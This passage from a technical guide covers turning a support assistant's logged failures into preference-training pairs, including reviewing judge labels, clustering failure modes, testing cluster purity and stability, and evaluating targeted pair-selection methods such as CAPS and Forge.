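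The reviewer should start with the pairs that have the narrowest score gaps, because that repairs the most labels. In the model above, a reviewer who checks 100 pairs finds about 31 reversed at a gap of 1 and two at a gap of 4. Training can also help identify pairs to check. In Cho and colleagues' experiments, the pairs to which GAPO gave the least weight contained a disproportionate share of the flipped labels. When the reviewer finds a reversed pair, the team can swap the two answers and keep the pair.

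Checking only narrow-gap pairs will miss a strong systematic error in the judge's scoring, because such an error produces wide gaps. The shop should also check some wide-gap pairs, especially those where the chosen answer is much longer or promises the customer something. The reviewer should see the refund policy and the order record but not the judge's scores.

Selecting pairs can expose a bias that a random sample would miss. Suppose the judge overrates long replies by 1 point on late refunds and underrates them by 1 point on delivery questions. In an equal mix, the errors cancel and the judge seems to have no length bias. If the team then builds a dataset with 80% late refunds, the judge overrates long replies by an average of 0.6 points.

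*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that accounts for a judge's bias when choosing which comparisons to send to it. The method uses a separate set of human labels to estimate human preferences and the judge's deviations from them together. It favours comparisons that remain informative about human preferences after allowing for those deviations. On Chatbot Arena data with 17 judges, the resulting policy's estimated shortfall from the best policy was 29.1% smaller than with a similar method that ignored the judge's bias when choosing comparisons. The test used a simple reward model with fixed features and did not train a language model. For most teams, the practical lesson is to recheck the judge after changing the mix of prompts.

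### Why kappa can't identify bad pairs

A rule such as "drop every pair with a Cohen's kappa below 0.6" may sound like a sensible quality check, but a single pair has no kappa. Kappa measures two raters' agreement beyond chance over a whole set of items:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A single pair shows only whether the judge and the reviewer agree on it, which isn't enough to estimate how often they would agree by chance.

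If they label 100 pairs, agree on 80, and each prefer the newer answer half the time, then $p_e=0.5$ and $\kappa=0.6$. Kappa doesn't show which labels are wrong. The reviewer may be wrong in some of the 20 disagreements, and both may be wrong in some of the 80 agreements. If they agree on 80 pairs but each prefer the newer answer 90% of the time, then $p_e=0.82$ and $\kappa=-0.11$. The same 80 agreements are now fewer than chance predicts, because a shared preference for the newer answer could produce nearly all of them.

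Kappa is useful for assessing a judge, a criterion or a prompt class. If the shop's judge and staff have a low kappa on "promises only what the refund policy allows", the team should read the disagreements and rewrite the criterion or change the judge before building pairs from those marks. To assess a single pair, the team can check the score gap and how much the scores vary between runs, or ask someone to read both answers.

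## How are failures grouped into single failure modes?

A failed criterion shows what is wrong with a reply, but not what caused the mistake. Suppose that 60 of the shop's replies fail "promises only what the refund policy allows". In most of them, the assistant had the right policy but invented an exception. In others, the search step retrieved last year's policy, which allowed 45 days, and the assistant followed it. In a few, the assistant misread the purchase date. These are three separate failure modes, because a failure mode is a recurring mistake described by how it happens. A preference pair that discourages invented exceptions won't stop the search step from retrieving an outdated policy.

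Large logs contain too many failed traces for anyone to read them all, so teams use software to group similar ones. Each group is called a failure cluster, and its traces presumably share one failure mode, though the grouping alone doesn't confirm this.

### Describe, embed and cluster

The usual procedure has five steps.

1. A language model reads each failed trace and writes a short description of the error.
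2. An embedding model places similar descriptions close together.
3. A clustering algorithm looks for dense groups of descriptions.
4. A language model reads a few members of each cluster and names it.
5. A person checks a sample of the members.

For the first step, *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to list what a correct answer would need and check the failed answer against each point, quoting the evidence. Where possible, the model also gets other models' correct answers to the same question. It then picks the first major error, because later mistakes often follow from it. For the headphones trace, the description might be "states the 30-day limit correctly, then grants a refund under an exception that isn't in the policy".

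These descriptions are often wrong. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro explain household robots' failures from video and the robots' plans. Its explanations agreed with experts' explanations in 76% of simulated cases and 57% of real ones. A text log is easier to interpret than a video, but a wrong description will still put a trace in the wrong cluster.

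A common choice for the third step is HDBSCAN, which doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. It measures the distance between two descriptions $a$ and $b$ as

$$d_{\text{reach}}(a,b)=\max\{c_k(a),\;c_k(b),\;d(a,b)\},$$

where $d(a,b)$ is their ordinary distance and $c_k(a)$ is the distance from $a$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. A description with few neighbours has a large $c_k$, which puts it far from everything. The algorithm joins all the descriptions by the shortest possible links, then removes the links one by one, longest first, so that the whole set falls apart into smaller groups. Groups below a minimum size don't count. Of the rest, HDBSCAN keeps those that hold together over the widest range of distances, and everything else goes into a leftover bin labelled "noise".

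That bin can be large. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) generated test questions to find language models' weaknesses and clustered the failures with HDBSCAN. Depending on the model, 31.7% to 50.5% of the cases ended up in the bin. Calling them "noise" is misleading, because a leftover trace may show a rare failure, combine two common ones or have a poor description.

### Why it matters what you embed

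The embedding decides what counts as similar. Take four failed traces from the shop:

| | Customer's question | Assistant's error |
|---|---|---|
| A | Refund for headphones after 40 days | Invents an exception for first-time buyers |
| B | Refund for a kettle after 45 days | Refuses correctly, but doesn't offer store credit |
| C | Free repair of a toaster after the warranty has ended | Invents a warranty extension for loyal customers |
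| D | Free repair of a lamp after the warranty has ended | Refuses correctly, but doesn't mention the paid repair service |

If the team embeds the questions, the clusters are prompt classes, with A and B under late refunds and C and D under expired warranties. If it embeds the errors, A and C are grouped as invented policies, and B and D as missing remedies.

Huang and colleagues chose their embedding for this reason. GPT-5.2 described how each answer differed from the correct one, and they embedded this description together with the question. Because the embedding included the question, some clusters still look like topics. For example, one cluster of GPT-5.2's own failures was about hyperfine splitting, a subject in spectroscopy. A team that wants to cluster failures by mechanism should try embedding only the error description, with product names, dates and order numbers removed.

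Saban (2026), in *FailureScope*, groups tasks by which models fail them. The data were 1,253 benchmark tasks that at least one of four leading models had failed, with results from 18 models. Each task has a text embedding $\hat z_{\text{sem}}$ and a list of passes and failures $\hat z_{\text{beh}}$, which Saban joined end to end with a weight $\alpha$ on the text:

$$z=[\,\alpha\,\hat z_{\text{sem}}\;\|\;(1-\alpha)\,\hat z_{\text{beh}}\,].$$

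The table shows how the clusters changed with the weight:

| Weight on the text | Clusters | Clusters with tasks from several benchmarks | Left over | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pass/fail results only) | 16 | 81.2% | 20.3% | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 86.7% | 3.0% | 0.119 |
| 0.3 | 14 | 78.6% | 23.7% | 0.28 |
| 0.7 | 8 | 25.0% | 16.4% | 0.08 |
| 1 (text only) | 15 | 40.0% | 45.2% | 0.09 |

A task's silhouette is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is its average distance to its own cluster and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. Values near 1 mean compact, separate clusters, and values near 0 mean that they overlap. Saban prefers a weight of 0.1 and attributes the choice to the silhouette, but a weight of 0.3 has a much better silhouette in the table. The advantage of 0.1 is that it leaves few tasks unclustered.

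When tasks were clustered by text alone, most clusters stayed within one benchmark, much as question embeddings would separate refund questions from warranty questions. Using pass/fail results broke up these topic clusters. But the same models can fail two tasks for different reasons, so this doesn't show that a cluster has one mechanism. The leading models all failed 836 of the tasks, so their results can't distinguish those tasks from one another. 55.2% of the pass/fail entries were missing, and Saban filled them with each model's average.

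A production log has results from only one model for each request. To use this method, the shop would have to run every failed prompt through several other models and score the answers. It would then learn which requests are hard for the same models. Writing an error description takes one call and gives the shop more information about what its own assistant did.

### Comparing failures with nearby successes

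A model that names a cluster from its most typical members tends to describe it too broadly. Given five replies with invented exceptions, it might write "invents exceptions for late refunds" even if the assistant handles most late refunds well.

Huang and colleagues therefore also show the model examples from the boundary between failures and correct answers. For each cluster, the model receives a few failures from the centre and several from the edge, and each edge failure is paired with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. In the shop's log, an edge failure might be a request after 31 days from a customer who mentions being new to the shop. The nearest success might be another request after 31 days, from a customer who says nothing about themselves. The comparison suggests a narrower description, that the assistant invents an exception when the customer gives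 it something to base one on.

Five annotators rated the descriptions at 4.3 to 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness, specificity and usefulness. The ratings are for the whole procedure, so they don't show how much the matched successes contributed. A support log is a good place to try matching failures with successes, since it contains far more successes than a set of test questions. But a success has no error to describe, so the shop would have to match them by question.

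### A catalogue that grows with each failure

Instead of clustering embeddings, a language model can sort the failures one at a time. Yuan and Qian (2026), in *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data*, do this in Forge, a system that improves prompts and creates new training examples from failures. The model sees the names and descriptions of the failure modes found so far, along with one failed run, its score and any feedback. It must then do one of three things:

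- **Assign** the failure to an existing mode. This is the preferred choice whenever a description already covers the mechanism.
- **Create** a new mode, but only if no existing one describes the mechanism at the right level.
- **Rename** a mode and assign the failure to it, if the mode is the right place but its name or description is too narrow, too broad or inaccurate.

The instructions tell the model to group failures by mechanism and ignore the topic, the wording and the people or products involved. A description mustn't mention the particular example, but someone who has never seen that example should be able to use the description to produce similar failures. If the model returns an invalid answer, the catalogue stays as it was.

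In one of Yuan and Qian's runs, an agent had to follow every classical artist on Spotify with at least 16 followers. It followed five and missed a sixth because it had looked only at the first page of results. Later, it accepted only two of the ten Venmo payment requests it was supposed to accept, again because its list was incomplete. Both failures went into one mode, "incomplete paginated search". Clustering by embeddings of the two requests would probably have put them in separate groups.

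For the shop, the sorting might go like this:

| Failed trace | Action | Catalogue afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A, the headphones | Create | Invented refund exception |
| A camera after 50 days, with an invented holiday exception | Assign | Invented refund exception |
| C, the toaster | Rename | Invented policy exception |
| B, the kettle | Create | Invented policy exception; missing remedy |

The order in which the model processes failures affects how it groups them. If it had processed a dozen warranty cases before its first refund case, it might have created two separate modes. The rules have no action for merging or splitting modes, and when the model broadens a mode's description, it doesn't check whether the earlier members still fit. A team can fix most of this by finishing the catalogue, merging duplicates by hand and then reassigning every failure.

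Ashury-Tahan and colleagues separate defining the categories from assigning failures to them. A model drafts categories from one batch of error labels, revises them with further batches and reviews the final list before it assigns any failures. It can repeat the process within a category to get finer ones.

Gupta and colleagues compared both approaches on 100 simulated robot failures that experts had sorted into eight modes. BERTopic, a tool that clusters embedded texts, produced four groups. A language model gave them nearly interchangeable names: "robot planning failures", "robot task failures", "robot action errors" and "flawed robot plans". When a language model grouped the explanations itself, it scored 0.90 out of 1 for coverage of the experts' modes, against 0.88 for BERTopic with those names and 0.63 without them. Merging the language model's groupings from several differently worded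 prompts raised its score to 1.00. However, the model that did the grouping, OpenAI's o4-mini, also scored the coverage, and 100 failures is a small sample for a density-based method like BERTopic.

The difference was much larger in assigning failures to the finished list. A language model reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 85.5%, compared with 32.4% for choosing the mode with the most similar embedding. Even a team that finds its clusters with HDBSCAN should therefore consider using a language model for the final assignment.

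### How much do real groupings cover?

Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Data Flywheel*, describe one of the few groupings from a real deployment. NVIDIA runs an internal assistant for more than 30,000 employees. A router sends each question to one of seven specialised parts, for example for company policies or holidays, and another step rephrases the question for the document search. In three months, users gave 495 answers a thumbs-down:

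| Failure | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong routing (a question about vacation days in Canada went to the holiday calendar) | 26 | 5.25% |
| Wrong rephrasing ("RESS", for Real Estate and Site Services, became "Resource") | about 16 | 3.2% |
| Other | 453 | 91.5% |

The two named modes cover less than 9% of the cases. "Other" isn't a failure mode, and Shukla and colleagues list five more places where the system can fail, including document search, ranking and answer writing. The rephrasing figure is also an estimate. Staff read 250 of the cases and found 10 such errors. At that rate, the full set would contain about 20, not 16.

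NVIDIA chose two failures that it could trace to one component and fix by retraining that component. That is a sensible way to choose, but a team that reports only its named modes can easily seem to understand most of its failures. It should always report how many failures fall outside those modes.

A grouping can also cover nearly everything and still be of little use. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026), in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge*, analysed a competition for agents that handle industrial maintenance. The agents' runs had 36,884 failure labels with 999 different titles. The most common were:

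| Title | Labels |
|---|---|
| Lack of Final Answer | 3,588 |
| Inadequate Error Handling | 2,827 |
| Lack of Contextual Understanding | 1,551 |
| Inaction | 1,089 |
| Redundant Information Retrieval | 792 |

The failure titles "Incomplete Task Execution", "Lack of Progression" and "Insufficient Task Progression" mean nearly the same thing. To merge titles like these, Patel and colleagues embedded them and repeatedly joined the closest groups until the average distance between groups passed a threshold. The five largest clusters held about 35% of the labels, while most clusters had only one to three members. They point out that the result depends on the threshold and the embedding model, and that titles leave out context.

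The larger problem is that the titles describe symptoms rather than causes. A failure titled "Lack of Final Answer" may have occurred because a tool crashed, because the agent repeated the same search or because it ran out of steps. Better clustering can't separate these causes when the title omits them. In the final taxonomy, a parent category for unfinished tasks covers more than 75% of the failures, and no single correction could address them all.

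ErrorMap's general list of failures is similarly limited for a product team. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues applied the method to about 7,000 failures, a roughly 10% sample from 83 models on 35 datasets, and got 17 categories. The most common were faulty logic, missing required elements and wrong calculations. The paper reports no overlaps between categories, but the description of "Specification Misinterpretation" includes badly formatted parameters, which could also be a "Tool/API Usage Error". The headphones reply would probably count as a "Factual Error", along with wrong delivery dates and misquoted prices. Such a list is useful for comparing models, but a team that wants to correct one behaviour needs categories built from its own log.

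### Three tests before using a cluster

**Purity.** A reviewer reads a random sample of the cluster's traces and labels the failure mode of each, without seeing the cluster's name. Purity is the share of traces with the most common label. If the reviewer labels 27 of 30 traces "invented exception", purity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 74% to 97%. One of the labels should be "not a failure", because if a judge keeps making the same mistake, the wrongly flagged traces will resemble one another and form a high-purity cluster. When NVIDIA used a judge to look for routing errors, only 32 of the 140 cases the judge flagged were real errors. (Shukla and colleagues give the judge's accuracy as 77%, but that seems to be the share of false alarms.)

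Tiny clusters can easily have high purity, so the team also needs to know how much of the failure mode a cluster contains. Suppose a cluster has 120 traces, 90% of them invented exceptions, and the log has 880 other failed traces. If a reviewer reads 100 of those 880 and finds 6 invented exceptions, the full 880 contain about 53. The cluster holds 108 of the estimated 161 invented exceptions, or about 67%.

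Huang and colleagues used a quicker test. Annotators saw five failures, four from one cluster and one from another, and picked out the intruder 93.3% of the time, against 20% for guessing. This shows that the clusters differ, but they may differ in topic rather than in error. A warranty question stands out among four refund questions whatever the errors are. The shop should take the intruder from the same prompt class as the other four, so that annotators can identify it only by its error. The test also excludes the leftover bin, which held up to half of the failures in the study.

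**Stability.** The team draws a random 80% of the failed traces, clusters them again and looks for the new cluster that best matches the old one. A common measure is the number of traces in both clusters divided by the number in either:

$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

If 96 of the original 120 traces are in the new sample, and the best-matching cluster has 90 traces, 80 of them from the original cluster, then $J=80/(96+90-80)\approx0.75$. The team repeats this perhaps 20 times. A cluster that often dissolves is a poor basis for training data. For a growing catalogue, the equivalent test is to shuffle the order of the traces.

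Most published checks vary something else. Huang and colleagues changed HDBSCAN's settings and found that pairs of failures that had shared a cluster at least once were together in 55% to 82% of the settings on average, depending on the model. At the lower end, many pairs separate when the settings change, though Huang and colleagues call the rates consistently high. Patel and colleagues changed the embedding model, but they were clustering the competitors' strategies, not the failures. Of the 25 most central examples in five clusters, only 6 for planning and 11 for execution stayed central in the matching clusters.

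Saban shuffled each model's passes and failures among the tasks. The real data had a silhouette score of 0.140 in that run, and none of the 1,000 shuffled versions scored close to it. But Saban kept the cluster labels from the real data, which the shuffled data was unlikely to fit. Clustering each shuffled version again would be a fairer comparison.

A cluster can be pure and stable and still have several causes. Every reply in a cluster called "promises a refund that the policy forbids" may do exactly that, but some may have followed an outdated document while others invented an exception. To check whether the failures share a cause, the team makes one change that should fix them and reruns a sample. For invented exceptions, it could add "the refund policy has no exceptions" to the system prompt.

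It should also rerun the same traces without the change, because some failures disappear by chance. If 8 of 30 replies are correct on a plain rerun and 26 are correct with the added sentence, most of the cluster probably has one cause. Someone should read the other 4. If a trace's retrieved document is out of date, the document search needs fixing, and the trace doesn't belong in the preference data. The added sentence can also hide a bad document by overruling it, so the reviewer should check the retrieved policy even in the traces the sentence fixed.

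### Rare failures and failures nobody flagged

Rare failures tend not to get their own failure mode. If a failure occurs five times in a log and the team analyses a random 10% of its failures, there is a 59% chance that the sample contains none of the five. Any that are sampled may be too few to form a cluster, for which Saban's minimum was 10 tasks. A growing catalogue has no minimum, but the instruction to prefer existing modes can result in an unusual failure being assigned to a mode that doesn't quite fit. Gupta and colleagues let their model mark such cases as outliers, and they suggest using these to revise the list.

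Rare modes also get little attention once they are in the catalogue. Yuan and Qian allocate attempts at writing new training examples in proportion to how often each mode occurs. With 30 attempts and five modes that occur 40, 12, 6, 1 and 1 times, the first three modes get 20, 6 and 3 attempts. That leaves one attempt for the last two modes, so one of them gets none.

How often a failure occurs is a poor guide to how much harm it does. One reply that reveals another customer's address is worse than 40 that forget to mention store credit. The shop should therefore sort the leftover bin by the weight of the failed criterion and have someone read the serious cases first. A person can recognise a failure mode from two or three examples and then search the log for more.

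No grouping method can find failures that nobody flagged. If the rubric has no criterion about privacy, the reply with the address may get full marks and never reach the clustering step. User ratings leave similar gaps. Over three months, NVIDIA's assistant received roughly 26,000 queries (about 2,000 a week), and users rated 1,224 of the answers, fewer than 5%.

The team can look for such failures only among the traces that passed. Traces with complaints, withdrawn promises or customers asking the same thing again are good places to start, but the team should also read a random sample. If it reads 200 passing traces and finds nothing wrong, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or 750 failures in a log of 50,000 passing traces. When a reviewer finds a new kind of failure, the team can add a criterion for it and score the old traces again.

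## Does isolating one failure mode give a cleaner training signal?

Once the shop has a cluster of invented exceptions, it can build pairs from that cluster alone. Some vendors of evaluation tools recommend this. Future AGI's *LLM Eval vs RLHF Feedback Loops in 2026* describes two ways to make pairs. Path A pairs a high-scoring trace with a low-scoring one from the same prompt class. Path B uses a typical failure from a cluster as the rejected answer and a model's rewrite of it as the chosen one. According to the article, which reports no experiment, Path B has the better signal-to-noise ratio because "the cluster already isolates a single failure mode".

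The two paths differ in more than the clustering. Path A pairs answers to different prompts, so the DPO formula no longer holds and the labels partly reflect which prompt was easier. Path B pairs each failed answer with a correction for the same prompt, so it could do better even if the team picked its failures at random. A fair test of clustering would compare corrections of clustered failures with corrections of unclustered ones.

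### A small model of signal and noise

Suppose that the chosen answer beats the rejected one by $d$ on the target criterion, such as promising only what the refund policy allows. The two answers also differ in $m$ other ways, such as tone, layout and level of detail. Let these stray differences be independent, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $s$. Their sum has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt m$, so the signal-to-noise ratio of one pair is $d/(s\sqrt m)$. Over $n$ pairs with the same target, the signal adds up to $nd$, while the stray differences partly cancel:

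$$\text{SNR}=\frac{nd}{s\sqrt{mn}}=\frac{d}{s}\sqrt{\frac{n}{m}}.$$

Suppose $d=1$ and $s=0.5$. Two separate samples might differ in nine other ways, giving a ratio of 0.67 per pair, while a careful correction might differ from the original in only one other way, giving a ratio of 2. Reducing the stray differences from nine to one helps as much as collecting nine times as many pairs.

Clustering can raise $n$. If invented exceptions make up 5% of the shop's failures, a random set of 1,000 pairs contains about 50 of them. A set built from the cluster could contain 1,000, which would make the ratio about 4.5 times as high, but it would contain nothing about the other failures. If the shop trains on all its failures anyway, grouping the invented exceptions adds no pairs and doesn't change the DPO loss.

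Clustering can also reduce the work of checking. If 100 failures have the same cause, someone who knows the refund policy can decide once what the right reply must contain, and a model can follow that instruction to write all 100 corrections. A mistake in the instruction would then affect all 100 corrections.

The ratio grows with $n$ only because the stray differences are independent. Suppose that every correction is also longer than the answer it replaces, by an amount $b$ on the same scale. This difference adds up as fast as the signal does. If it counts as noise, the ratio becomes

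$$\text{SNR}=\frac{d\sqrt n}{\sqrt{ms^2+nb^2}},$$

which never rises above $d/b$. The table uses $b=0.5$:

| Pairs | Separate samples, nine stray differences | Corrections, one stray difference | The same corrections, all longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 6.7 | 20 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 21 | 63 | 2.0 |

With more than eight pairs, the untidy samples have a better signal-to-noise ratio than the corrections that share a habit. A purer cluster wouldn't remove the habit, because it comes from whoever writes the corrections. The shop can look for it by comparing the chosen and rejected responses on length, layout and stock phrases.

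*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) provides some evidence of this effect in real training. It compares two kinds of dataset with the same prompts and the same underlying difference in quality. In the first, one model wrote all the chosen answers and another wrote all the rejected ones. In the second, a judge picked both answers from a pool of models. Reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy's implicit reward is higher for the chosen answer, differed by about 27% between the two. The proposed explanation is that the policy trained on the first dataset had also learned to tell the two models apart. A file of corrections written by one strong model has the same structure as that dataset.

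A shared difference isn't always harmful, however. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics problems. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote every chosen answer and a 3-billion-parameter model wrote every rejected one, yet the trained model improved. Its science and coding scores rose further when larger models wrote the chosen answers. The stronger models also reasoned better, so much of the shared difference was worth learning in this case.

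### Which difference does the model learn?

A preference label doesn't record why the chosen answer won. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, call this problem attribution ambiguity.

In one experiment, Lee and colleagues built four sets of pairs from the same 3,500 mathematics problems, one for each combination of right and wrong final answers on the chosen and rejected sides. The model scored about 71.1% before training and between 71.9% and 73.0% afterwards. Preferring right answers to wrong ones worked best, but even preferring wrong answers to right ones raised the score. Much of the improvement must therefore have come from something other than the final answer, perhaps the quality of the reasoning.

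Wang and colleagues, who work mainly at Tencent, try to reduce the ambiguity by building each pair around one criterion. Their method, CAPS, works as follows:

1. A model reads a criterion and writes questions for which it should matter.
2. Several models answer each question, for a total of 20 answers.
3. A rubric judge scores how well each answer meets the criterion, from 1 to 10. A blind judge, which doesn't see the criterion, scores overall quality on the same scale. Each scores every answer three times, and the median counts.
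4. An activation test drops questions for which meeting the criterion doesn't go with better overall quality.
5. An attribution ratio helps to select pairs from the questions that remain.

For the activation test, answers with a rubric score above 7 count as meeting the criterion and those below 7 as failing it. Each group needs at least two answers. The test then computes an effect size from the blind judge's scores:

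$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\bar B_{\text{meet}}-\bar B_{\text{fail}}}{s_p},$$

where $\bar B$ is a group's average blind score and $s_p$ is the pooled standard deviation within the groups. CAPS keeps the question if the result is between 0.5 and 2.0. If the shop's honest replies average 8, its invented exceptions average 7 and $s_p$ is 1.2, the effect size is 0.83 and the question stays. The upper limit removes questions where the difference is too obvious. It also removes some by accident: if three answers all score 7 and three others all score 6, the standard deviation is zero and the effect size is infinite.

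In this test, a blind judge that isn't given the refund policy may prefer the warm reply with the invented exception. The effect size would then be negative, and CAPS would discard the question that the shop wants to train on. The shop should therefore give the blind judge the retrieved policy, but not the criterion.

### What the attribution ratio measures

For a pair, let $\Delta_A$ be the gap between the rubric judge's two scores and $\Delta_B$ the gap between the blind judge's. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the attribution ratio is

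$$\text{AR}=\frac{\Delta_A}{\max(\Delta_A,\Delta_B)}.$$

CAPS requires a ratio of at least 0.6. Both gaps must favour the chosen answer, the blind gap must be between 1 and 5, and the chosen answer needs a blind score of at least 6. Wang and colleagues print three example pairs, with the chosen answer's score first:

| Question | Criterion | Rubric judge | Blind judge | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
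| Which drug for high blood fats is safe for the muscles? | Names omega-3 fatty acids and explains why | 9, 1 | 8, 6 | 1 |
| Must a painter personally repay his studio's loan? | Applies the rule that a founder has unlimited liability | 9, 5 | 9, 7 | 1 |
| What are some other ways to say "thank you for your help"? | Gives several varied alternatives | 9, 5 | 10, 9 | 1 |

In the first pair, the rejected answer recommends fenofibrate, which carries a risk of muscle disease. The blind judge gave this fluent answer 6, and the rubric judge gave it 1. The gaps are 8 and 2, so the ratio is $8/8=1$. If the gaps had been 2 and 5, the ratio would have been 0.4, and CAPS would have dropped the pair because the answers differed mostly in other ways.

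But a ratio of 1 doesn't prove that the criterion caused the preference. In the third pair, the chosen answer offers about twice as many phrases as the rejected one. The blind judge may have given its extra point for variety or for length, and the ratio would be 1 either way. The rubric judge may also have rewarded the longer list, since both judges are DeepSeek-V3.2 with different instructions and may share a bias. A harsher rubric judge would also raise the ratio by widening $\Delta_A$, even if the answers stayed the same. Wang and colleagues use the ratio for ranking and don't treat it as the share of a preference that the criterion explains.

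The ranking is also less about attribution than it seems. CAPS ranks pairs by the ratio times the blind gap, which simplifies to the smaller of the two gaps:

$$\text{AR}\times\Delta_B=\frac{\Delta_A\,\Delta_B}{\max(\Delta_A,\Delta_B)}=\min(\Delta_A,\Delta_B).$$

A pair with gaps of 5 and 5 therefore outranks the pair about omega-3, with gaps of 8 and 2. The rule reasonably favours pairs in which both judges see a clear difference, but it doesn't pick out the pairs that differ only on the criterion.

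To find out what caused a preference, the team has to change one thing at a time. It could replace the five similar thank-you phrases with five varied ones and score the list again. For the headphones reply, it could remove only the invented exception and see how much the blind score changes. A minimal correction like this tests the cause and also serves as a training example.

### How well did CAPS work?

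Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with DPO and compared several ways of selecting pairs from the same pool of answers. IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and PLawBench tests practical legal work. The last four rows add the parts of CAPS one by one:

| Selection of pairs | IFBench | PLawBench |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.67 | 41.29 |
| Random | 29.67 | 33.39 |
| Blind judge alone | 31.67 | 42.49 |
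| Rubric judge alone | 31.00 | 44.10 |
| Both judges, without the activation test or the ratio | 28.67 | 46.21 |
| With the activation test | 31.33 | 46.65 |
| With a minimum ratio as well | 33.00 | 46.95 |
| With ranking as well (full CAPS) | 35.00 | 47.89 |

The full method did best on both tests, but on legal work, pairs selected without the activation test or the ratio gave 4.9 of the 6.6 points gained. On IFBench, the same pairs did slightly worse than random ones, and the filters produced most of the gain. Some filters also changed the number of pairs, so the rows don't measure the effect of attribution alone.

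Random pairs, in which chance decided which answer was marked as chosen, raised the IFBench score by 4 points. Without this control, researchers could easily have credited the gain to good labels. On legal work, random pairs lowered the score by almost 8 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that legal answers more often differ on a point of law, so a random label more often teaches the wrong rule.

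CAPS did well against human-labelled data, but the gains varied by task. Training on 20,000 CAPS pairs gave higher scores than training on 35,000 HelpSteer3 pairs on IFBench (35.00 against 32.33) and in creative writing (74.53 against 58.96). On medical questions, 2,000 CAPS pairs only matched HelpSteer3 (45.30 against 45.19). In a more controlled comparison, which used criteria from 5,000 HelpSteer3 pairs, training on 6,500 CAPS pairs gave an IFBench score of 32.33, against 31.33 for 10,000 HelpSteer3 pairs. Doubling the CAPS pairs to 13,000 brought no gain.

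Each result comes from a single training run. A model wrote the questions, so they may be tidier than those in a support log. The method is also wasteful. To get about 2,000 medical pairs, it generated roughly 896,000 answers and made 5.4 million judge calls, at an estimated cost of $1,600 to $1,900.

The legal dataset's 6,158 pairs cover 2,019 legal provisions, or about three pairs per provision. In terms of the model above, CAPS reduces the stray differences within a pair, but it doesn't gather many pairs around one target. The results therefore support using clean pairs but provide little evidence on the vendors' claim about training on one failure mode at a time.

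A pair also doesn't seem to need to target only one provision. When Wang and colleagues grouped provisions that apply together, they obtained 16,001 pairs and a PLawBench score of 48.25, slightly above the 47.89 for single provisions. The grouped set was larger, which may explain the difference.

### Do targeted failures beat random ones?

The closest comparison comes from Forge, Yuan and Qian's system for improving prompts with new examples based on failures. The average scores on eight benchmarks were:

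| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 55.66 |
| Prompt search | 64.17 |
| With new examples based on random training items | 62.38 |
| With new examples based on catalogued failures | 68.24 |
| With four kinds of variation on each failure | 72.18 |

Compared with prompt search alone, adding random new examples made the result slightly worse, while adding targeted ones improved it by 4 points. This is good evidence for targeting, but the experiment didn't update the model's weights or use preference pairs. Yuan and Qian also used the new examples in reinforcement learning on three benchmarks, and scores rose by 8, 4 and 8 points. They didn't compare these results with training on the same number of untargeted examples, so the gains could come from having more data.

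Other evidence is weaker or points the other way. In the experiments with WildChat and LMSYS logs, prompts that had drawn complaints worked no better than random ones. Lee and colleagues selected the 5,000 pairs with the widest gap on one quality, such as whether each step of the reasoning follows from the last. On hard mathematics, models trained on these sets scored within 0.65 points of a model trained on all 16,500 pairs. But Lee and colleagues report no result for 5,000 random pairs, which might have done as well.

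Training on one type of example can also have little effect on other types. *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026) describes training on four types of preference, including attitudes to risk and time. A model trained on 1,000 examples of one type was most accurate on that type but did not generalise well to the others. Training on a mix gave more even results, but slightly lower accuracy on some types.

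Nobody seems to have published a direct test of the vendors' claim, but *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) has a useful design for one. It compares four ways of building pairs from the same 1,513 prompts and candidate answers, trains three models with each, and includes random pairs with random labels as a control. The shop could likewise build four sets of equal size: corrections of clustered failures, corrections of random failures, and fresh samples for the prompts in each of those two groups. Comparing them would separate the effect of clustering from the effect of corrections.

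### Over-correction and forgetting

If the rejected answer in every pair grants a refund, the model may learn to refuse refunds that the policy allows. In *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the CAPS developers, measured this kind of over-correction. They collected a 4-billion-parameter model's answers that broke an instruction about format, wording or language but were otherwise sound. The model then corrected these answers using hints from a stronger model, which produced 1,443 pairs.

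For 282 of the failures, the researchers also wrote a new prompt that the failed answer satisfied. If an answer had three bullet points when the user wanted two, for example, the new prompt might ask for three. Under the new prompt, the failed answer became the chosen one and the correction became the rejected one.

They then tested the models on 146 held-out pairs of answers, each with both prompts. After training on corrections alone, the implicit reward was higher for the correction under the original prompt in 99.3% of cases. Under the new prompt, where the failed answer was the right one, the reward was higher for that answer in 6.8% of cases. Adding the reverse pairs raised these figures to 100% and 62.3%. Repeating 282 of the ordinary pairs instead left accuracy under the new prompt at 6.8%, so the improvement didn't come from extra data. Three repetitions of the training gave similar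 results.

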